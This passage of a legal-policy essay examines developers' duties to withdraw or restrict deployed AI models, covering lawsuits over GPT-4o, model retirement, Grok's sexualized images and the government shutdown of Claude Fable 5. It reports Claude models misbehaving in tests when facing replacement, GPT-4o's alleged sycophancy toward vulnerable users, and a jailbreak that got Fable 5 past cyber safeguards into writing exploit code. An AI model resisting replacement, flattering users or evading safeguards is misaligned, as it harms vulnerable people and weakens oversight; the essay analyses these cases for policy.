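OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it, and about people who ignored his cries for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

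OpenAI also blamed misuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, and relied on its terms of use and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, found it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking the rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued in the wider litigation that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

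Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a safeguard can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still fail in the conversations that matter most. Causation is the harder issue. The family has to show that a different response from ChatGPT would probably have changed the outcome.

OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT while it defended the case, adding parental controls in September 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a planned feature that would let adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they might need support. California's rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. The rule does not apply to strict product liability, so whether ChatGPT is a product could also affect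 whether plaintiffs can use these changes as evidence.

### The litigation in late 2026

The San Francisco judge who coordinated the first twelve California suits in February 2026 also put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In October the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The group expected them to join the coordinated proceeding, which its *Case Update* describes as arising from GPT-4o. By then the model had been gone from ChatGPT for eight months, so withdrawing a model may prevent new injuries but doesn't end a company's liability for earlier ones.

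Most of these complaints make much the same claims as the Raines'. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on the task of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly. This is a legal version of the argument that a developer owes a duty because it has invited people to rely on its safeguards. It shares a drawback with the rule on voluntary recalls, since a company that never promised protection would be harder to sue.

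Some of the alleged victims never used the chatbot. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in the coordinated proceeding, and a judge has allowed a separate suit on behalf of her son's estate to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has argued in one of the Florida State University cases that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A court might accept this argument and still find that the company had a duty to fix a known weakness in the model, because that duty does not depend on predicting what one user will do.

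In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's ChatGPT account blocked and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The man's former girlfriend had sued OpenAI, alleging that he used GPT-4o to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, as soon as it heard about the situation. Her lawyer said the order came in less than one business day. So a court can act quickly when the danger comes from one identifiable person and the remedy affects nobody else. An order to roll back a model for everyone would be much harder to obtain.

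*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida brought a similar case in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was trying to keep users engaged and make them dependent. These suits could produce orders that protect the public, but an accusation of misleading claims is an indirect way to address a dangerous model, because a company might respond by making more modest claims rather than changing the model.

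No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether OpenAI had a legal duty to change or withdraw GPT-4o after its release.

### How developers retire models

Developers routinely withdraw models without a court order. Running an old model uses computing power that could serve a newer one, and a company has to maintain and monitor every version it keeps online. Businesses that use models through an API (a connection that lets their own software send requests) therefore know that each model will eventually be withdrawn.

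Most businesses want a model to stay the same until it is retired. Developers let them choose a pinned version, which keeps the same weights and has a fixed name, often with a date in it. Businesses can instead use a general name, which the developer can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's API let GPT-4o customers pin one of several dated versions or follow the latest one from ChatGPT.

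A safety patch to a developer's newest model version doesn't protect customers pinned to an older one. The developer can put a better classifier in front of every version, because pinning freezes the model and not the system around it. But if the weights need changing, the developer has to withdraw the pinned version or break its promise not to change it.

Retiring a model can create a lot of work for its users even when the replacement is better. Suppose a clinic uses a pinned model to sort patient messages by urgency. Its staff have refined the instructions over several months and checked the results against nurses' judgment. A new model may rate "mild chest pain" differently, or it may add a sentence before the category that stops the clinic's software from reading the answer. The clinic has to repeat its checks before it can switch safely. If it has paid to fine-tune the old model on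 its own data, it usually loses that version too and has to train a new one.

Notice periods give customers time for this work. Anthropic promises at least 60 days before it retires a publicly released model. Google has usually given stable Gemini versions on its cloud platform a retirement date about a year after release, though preview versions can disappear with two weeks' notice. OpenAI has often given its API customers about three months. ChatGPT's own users have had much less:

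| What OpenAI removed | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview, from the API | April 14, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | Three months |
| GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| The ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, from the API | November 2025 | Mid-February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for good | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |

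### GPT-4o's two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, which it expected people to prefer, but many did not. Some complained that the change had ruined their working habits or writing projects, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and it returned that same week. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake, and observed that users seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology. He promised that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired GPT-4o.

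In January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by then, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

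OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, even though it was defending lawsuits over the model's behavior. Its conduct fits a commercial explanation better. The company brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, after giving its own account of the sycophancy problem, and in February 2026 it kept a version available through the API for the time being. Neither decision would make much sense if OpenAI had considered the model too dangerous to supply.

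The protests are evidence that people relied on GPT-4o, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them. One of the model's alleged dangers was that it made users emotionally dependent, so those who would miss it most may include some of the people it was harming. Their distress at losing it is part of the problem as well as a harm caused by fixing it. It still matters, because a sudden loss could be dangerous for someone in a fragile state, and Crootof's proposed duty of careful interference would cover that kind of harm. This is a reason to withdraw the model gradually and offer some human support. The concern about dependence also doesn't apply to everyone who protested. A novelist who liked the model's prose, for example, had lost a good tool.

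### Keeping the weights of retired models

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model.

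Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can learn from old ones. Models might also have interests that matter morally, though the company is very uncertain about this. Anthropic also cited safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. It hoped that a less final retirement would give them less reason to do so.

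Preserving a model's weights makes its withdrawal easier to reverse, which should make a cautious developer more willing to withdraw it before having all the facts. It also keeps older versions available for a rollback. Storing weights is cheap compared with serving a model, so a developer can keep every version it releases. In a lawsuit, preserved weights would let experts test how the model behaved, which the Raines' request for deletion could prevent. But a thief could steal the stored weights of a model withdrawn as too dangerous, so the developer would have to guard them as carefully as those of a model still in use.

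### Routine retirement and urgent danger

Routine retirements weaken one possible excuse for leaving a dangerous model online. A developer that withdraws models every few months to save computing power can hardly claim that withdrawal is impossible, or that its customers could never cope with it. If it will disrupt customers for its own convenience, it needs a good reason for refusing to disrupt them to prevent serious harm.

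But a company's power to withdraw a model for its own reasons does not create a duty to withdraw it for someone else's. A landlord's right to end a lease to renovate an apartment doesn't tell us when the landlord must evict a dangerous tenant. The retirements also show that withdrawal is manageable when customers have had time to prepare, but they are much weaker evidence about withdrawal without warning. The closest example is from August 2025, when OpenAI gave in and restored the model within days. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had a harsher experience in 2026, when they suddenly lost the model under a government order.

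Normal notice periods would be far too long for an urgent danger. In the earlier invented example, a model created $10 million of expected harm over the six months before its replacement. If the risk were spread evenly, about a third of that harm would fall within a 60-day notice period. The share might be higher, because attackers would learn from a public announcement which model to use and how long they had left. In April 2025, OpenAI finished its rollback only about two days after recognizing the problem.

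A developer can avoid some of this conflict by blocking the dangerous requests at once, without notice, and then giving customers the usual time to move before it retires the model. The clinic that sorts patients' messages would barely notice a new classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. If attackers keep getting past the classifier, the developer has to choose between the public's safety and its customers' time to prepare. The fallback systems that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would make that choice easier.

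## How Grok's image editing was restricted

OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update without being ordered to. When xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok in January 2026, regulators in several countries were already demanding answers. Elon Musk controls both xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) and the social network X. People can use Grok on X, where it replies publicly to posts, or through a separate app and website.

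Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Late that month, people began using them to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images without the subjects' consent. Grok posted many of the results on X. DW reports that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, was among the people depicted. Three teenagers in Tennessee later sued.

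The images were public, so nobody needed specialist tests to discover the problem. The underlying capability was no surprise to xAI. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the company had built a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it in marketing.

### How many images there were

The published estimates differ because they count different things. The research group AI Forensics began with 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok, posted from December 25 onwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. California's attorney general cited what seems to be the same study, which found that more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

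Other estimates were meant to cover everything Grok had posted. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. DW reports about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, including tens of thousands that appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of children at 23,000 or more, citing the same campaign group.

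Nobody can inspect millions of pictures individually, so these totals must depend on sampling or automated sorting, and someone has to judge a subject's age from the picture. "Sexualized" is also broader than "illegal", since it can include a picture of an adult in a bikini. Counts of public posts, however, leave out pictures people made privately in the app. The exact number matters little to the question of duty, because even a small fraction of the lowest total would be a serious harm that the company could see happening.

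### From a warning to a block

X first responded through its safety account, which warned users at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk at first laughed at the images.

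After the initial outcry, the company limited the image tools to paying subscribers. It then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. On January 14, X announced restrictions on editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) describes limits on editing for all Grok users, which would include subscribers. But To Vima's *EU launches probe into Musk’s Grok AI over illegal content* indicates that part of the block applied only to users in places where such images are illegal.

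The block came about three weeks after the trouble began and nine days after the British regulator first contacted X. OpenAI finished its rollback four days after the sycophantic update reached all users, even though it had to replace a whole model. xAI could presumably have switched off image editing within hours while it built a more precise restriction, so the delay seems to have come mostly from deciding what to do.

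The people in the pictures suffered most of the harm. Subscribers lost one feature, and the company lost whatever revenue it brought in. A patch stops Grok from making more of these images, but it can't undo this kind of harm, because people who saved the old ones still have them and X can delete only the copies on its own site.

### Does a paywall count as a rollback?

The paywall was a rollback only for people who didn't pay. O'Brien and colleagues would class it as a user-based restriction.

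Such restrictions can be reasonable when they limit access to people with a legitimate purpose, as Anthropic's vetting of researchers tries to do. But a paid subscription is almost no evidence of a person's purpose. Requiring one may deter some abusers, because a card payment makes them easier to identify, and it would certainly reduce the number of people with access. That reduction might help if the danger depended on volume, but each of these images injures a particular person, whether or not its maker has a subscription.

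Virginia argues in its lawsuit, which Rankin describes, that the paywall did not stop people from making the images and "simply made that generation profitable". The objection is fair because a developer that charges for a function it knows is harmful can hardly call itself a bystander. The paywall would be easier to defend as a stopgap for a day or two while engineers built the block, though switching the feature off would still have been safer.

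### What still worked afterwards

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok was still producing sexualized images of people, even when the user said the subject had not consented. Virginia alleges that people could still make nonconsensual images through the standalone app and website after X announced the January restrictions. It also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks and that the companies were slow to respond. These tests and allegations suggest that xAI blocked only some ways of making such images, though they don't show how far the number of images fell, and it may have fallen a lot.

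One reason is that Grok is several products. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* distinguishes the original chatbot from the version embedded in X, which reached a much larger audience. Vergnolle counts three variants. A block on the Grok account that replies to posts on X doesn't affect the app unless the company adds it there too. The developer could instead put one classifier in front of the image model to protect every product that uses it. That might block more legitimate requests, but the developer would be much less likely to overlook a way of reaching the model.

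British law also put most of the pressure on X rather than on the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, explained on February 3 that the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines, pornography and services where users share material with each other. If a chatbot neither searches the internet nor lets users share what they make, the Act generally applies to an image made in a private exchange only if the image is pornographic, and the duty then is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it could investigate X for spreading them.

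A block limited by location also fails to protect someone whose country bans such images if the person making them lives in a country that doesn't. The Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people abroad can see, so X could comply fully and still leave such a picture of a British woman visible outside the UK.

### What the authorities did

| Authority | Law | First steps | Early December 2026 |
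|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Contacted X on January 5; opened an investigation on January 12 | Deciding whether X broke the law |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices | Opened an investigation on January 14; sent a demand on January 16 | No announced result |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation on January 26 | No decision |
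| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Sued on November 23 | Cases pending |

Ofcom (2026) moved fastest of the four, giving X four days to explain itself and opening an investigation three days after the deadline. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, took appropriate steps to keep users from seeing such content, and removed it quickly. Ofcom can require specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

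Ofcom called the January 14 restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The News International reports that in October Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, and disclosed further restrictions on Grok. By then X had also changed its age checks, after Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography. So X and xAI were still changing their products nine months into the case, before any finding against them. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation on February 3 into how X and xAI had used personal data. That investigation covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, which partly makes up for Ofcom's inability to pursue the standalone service.

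The European case concerns similar duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says X may also have had to send the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's functions. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* says that fine was for other breaches, such as deceptive design.

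Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that every variant of Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed them all. If the Commission agrees, a company won't be able to escape the duty to assess a connected product by leaving it out of its report. The investigation was still open on December 3, more than ten months after it began.

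California made the most direct demand. In a letter, Attorney General Rob Bonta told xAI to stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit images of minors or of people who had not consented. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response. Bonta sent the letter even though he acknowledged the steps xAI had taken that week, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026). One of the laws he cited had come into force two weeks earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* lists the case as under investigation, and California does not appear to have announced any further step.

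Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. A national block works quickly and without the company's cooperation, but people who used Grok for homework or translation lose it too. When Tesla agreed to remove the rolling-stop function, drivers kept their cars and the rest of the software. Only xAI could make a comparably narrow change to Grok, so an outside authority can either order the company to make it or cut off the whole service.

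Virginia and Oregon are suing mainly over what the companies told the public, arguing that X made misleading statements in January about its new restrictions. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, the surrender of profits and an order against further violations. As with the states' suits against OpenAI, a company could answer such claims partly by promising less. But the Virginia suit also treats Grok's weak safeguards as a deliberate business choice, and if a court accepts that, more modest advertising will do little to fix the violation.

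### A duty about content that worked as a duty about a capability

None of the laws behind these investigations requires a developer to roll back a model. The British and European laws require a platform to manage the risk of illegal content, but leave it some choice of method. Ofcom stresses that it doesn't tell platforms which posts to remove. Still, the only practical way for X to comply was to stop Grok from making illegal images. In principle, X could have kept the image tools and hired enough moderators to catch every illegal picture, but the estimates imply thousands of images an hour, too many for that to be realistic.

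California demanded that xAI stop creating the images. xAI could do this only by blocking the function that created them, so a demand about content became, in effect, a demand to take a capability away from users. It did not require xAI to retrain the model. The change was a safeguard, like most measures developers take after release, and the model may still be able to make every one of these images.

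This kind of law is much less useful against other dangerous capabilities. A sexual image of a child is illegal in itself, so a regulator can act on the output without deciding how dangerous the model is. A description of a software flaw usually isn't illegal, and the same text may go to an attacker or to the engineer who will fix it. A criminal can also use a chatbot's advice without anyone posting it on a social network, so the Online Safety Act would do little about a model that privately helped someone plan a cyberattack.

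Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the European Union's new ban on AI systems that make such images requires safeguards in the system itself. The ban therefore closes the gap for standalone services. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe would do better to enforce its existing laws. That is a reasonable complaint about the slow case against X, but Ofcom's position on the standalone service shows that enforcement can't help where a law doesn't apply.

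### Are users responsible for what they make?

The company has consistently blamed the people who made the images. In November 2026 it said that they had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that the authorities should prosecute them. It also said it had acted promptly once it saw the misuse. In July, xAI had sued one user, accusing them of making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

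The company is right that these users did something seriously wrong. In Britain it has been a crime since February 6 to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. But that doesn't clear the company, because two parties can be responsible for the same harm. In the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, a group of attorneys general argues that xAI purposely designed Grok to be able to produce explicit material, then built it into X, where millions of people could easily use it on photographs that others had posted.

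The company's account also fits some users better than others. A person who spends hours defeating a filter bears most of the blame. But it is hard to describe the users who made millions of images in a couple of weeks that way when, according to Virginia, Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. xAI could have changed those instructions with almost no effort.

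A company that leaves the matter to the police also has to give them enough information to identify the users responsible. Harrison Dupré reports that xAI sends tips to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, but that the clearinghouse found more than 90% of them useless because they lacked key information.

xAI could point out that other "nudification" apps already existed, so that some of these people would have made the images anyway. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it has some force for the most determined users. But Virginia says most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent such images, and Grok offered the function inside a network where the victims' photographs and their acquaintances already were. Its marginal contribution was probably large.

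The stronger case for a duty is that a block would have taken very little from anyone with a legitimate purpose, since hardly anybody has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, the burden of a rollback outweighed the harm because millions of innocent users would have lost something valuable. By early January the company also knew about the misuse, could recognize much of it from the request or the finished picture, and controlled the servers that made every image. The developer of a model that finds software flaws could more fairly argue that users are responsible for misuse, because a harmful request to such a model can look exactly like an honest one.

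## How Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn by government order and restored

In June 2026, a dispute over such ambiguous requests led the US government to order Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards on the model's cybersecurity skills, and officials and the company disagreed about how much that mattered. Customers regained access nineteen days later, with a new classifier added.

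### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and had cybersecurity safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 ran without them and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in a program called Project Glasswing. Only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

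Anthropic expected people to find holes in the classifiers. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole range of harmful abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It hoped to make them so slow and costly that it could detect and stop an attacker before the damage spread. To help, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, which went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

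So Amazon's researchers did not reveal an unknown capability. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, then released it with safeguards it knew were imperfect. A developer in that position arguably has a stronger obligation to respond when someone reports a flaw in its safeguards, because responding quickly was part of its case for release.

### The request to fix or pull the model

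Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped alarm the Trump administration, which was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

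David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the officials' account in a June 13 post on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

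The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials also accused Anthropic of disregarding a new executive order and releasing Fable 5 without approval. But the order, which President Trump had signed on June 2, did not require Anthropic to ask for approval in June. It gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release.

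Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass.

The statement doesn't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model, so it is unclear what Amodei refused. If Anthropic refused even to work on a fix, that is hard to defend, because its safety plan depended on fixing jailbreaks quickly. If it agreed to work on one but wanted to keep the model online while it did so, whether it was right depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government spent "hours" begging the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's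 *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026). A few hours is very little time to train a new classifier, though it may be enough to make an existing one block more.

### The shutdown on June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restrictions applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

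Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening and kept its other models online. Before the letter arrived, officials had not publicly cited any law requiring Anthropic to act. The letter legally required it to act unless a court ruled otherwise. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model.

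The shutdown shows that a legal order can be poorly matched to the danger that prompted it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have cut off a Canadian programmer but not an American criminal using the jailbreak. Because Anthropic couldn't, millions of people whom the order did not mention also lost access to the model.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If attackers could get the same capabilities from other models, the bypass added almost no risk.

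Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that they involved prompts meant to support defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models.

The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, though, and an attacker might have got more by using the same technique on harder targets. Mythos 5 can find flaws that weaker models miss, so the most informative test would be whether the bypass let Fable 5 find one of those flaws. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe such a test.

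The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. Its first statement mentioned only the minor vulnerabilities, and its June 30 account added the code. Security teams often write such code to confirm that a flaw is real, and Anthropic called the episode a borderline case involving routine defensive work. But a list Anthropic published after the model's return includes exploit development among the "high-risk" activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Officials were right that a safeguard had failed, even if the failure did little harm.

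The officials' stronger claim, about a cyber weapon, has much less public support. They disclosed no specific threat, while Anthropic at least named the models it had compared. The available evidence favors Anthropic on the severity of the jailbreak, but most of it comes from the company or from people who wanted the order lifted.

### How the two models returned

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use it without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Although this version was more dangerous, the government knew who would be using it. The order restricted access, and nobody had asked Anthropic to remove the capability.

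Anthropic worked with the government on a better classifier for Fable 5. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That is a good result against one known technique, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier will handle the next one. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which are some of the tasks people most wanted the model for. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

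The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's check came sooner than NHTSA's check of Tesla's Autopilot update, which began only after the update had reached most of the cars. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, whose product it tested, and has seen no numbers. The opinion also makes the shutdown harder to explain, because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the first letter.

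Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks". Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and platform worldwide on July 1, before the versions sold by its cloud partners. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

The government obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a patch. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. These commitments may be sensible, but they go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, and Anthropic negotiated them in private while its best products were offline.

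### Export controls as a recall tool

The government could act this quickly because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose an export license requirement on a single company at once, without public consultation. It does so by sending the company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, instead of making general rules about which technologies need a license, as it normally does. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

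Under a related rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An export order could therefore apply to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's American offices.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Export rules can cover information as well as goods. A model's weights fit that description best, but users of a hosted model never receive them. The rules' definition of technology also includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool might count as technology.

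That theory supports a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein also doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

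Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* appeared after Bloomberg published the letter and is more skeptical. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The essay's main objection is that it is a considerable stretch to call using Fable 5 a release of the model. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and the bureau has said that potential access does not count as one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Somebody who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code.

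The government could reply that access is enough to copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot controlled technology.

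This argument is strong for foreigners inside the United States but less decisive for people abroad. There the government could say it was controlling an ordinary export, though it would still have to explain what had crossed the border. Under both analyses, the government has a possible argument but no precedent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and says it created uncertainty for cloud companies as well as AI developers, presumably because cloud customers also use technology that stays on the provider's servers.

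Even if the order was legal, export law is a poor tool for recalling a model. It is fast, and it doesn't require the government to wait for someone to be hurt. But it restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. It also has few procedural safeguards. NHTSA, by contrast, has to investigate before it can order Tesla to recall a car. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

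The Atlantic Council essay proposes that officials first make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. Anthropic accepts the general idea of such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Several bills in Congress would create a statutory process.

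### The customer who sued

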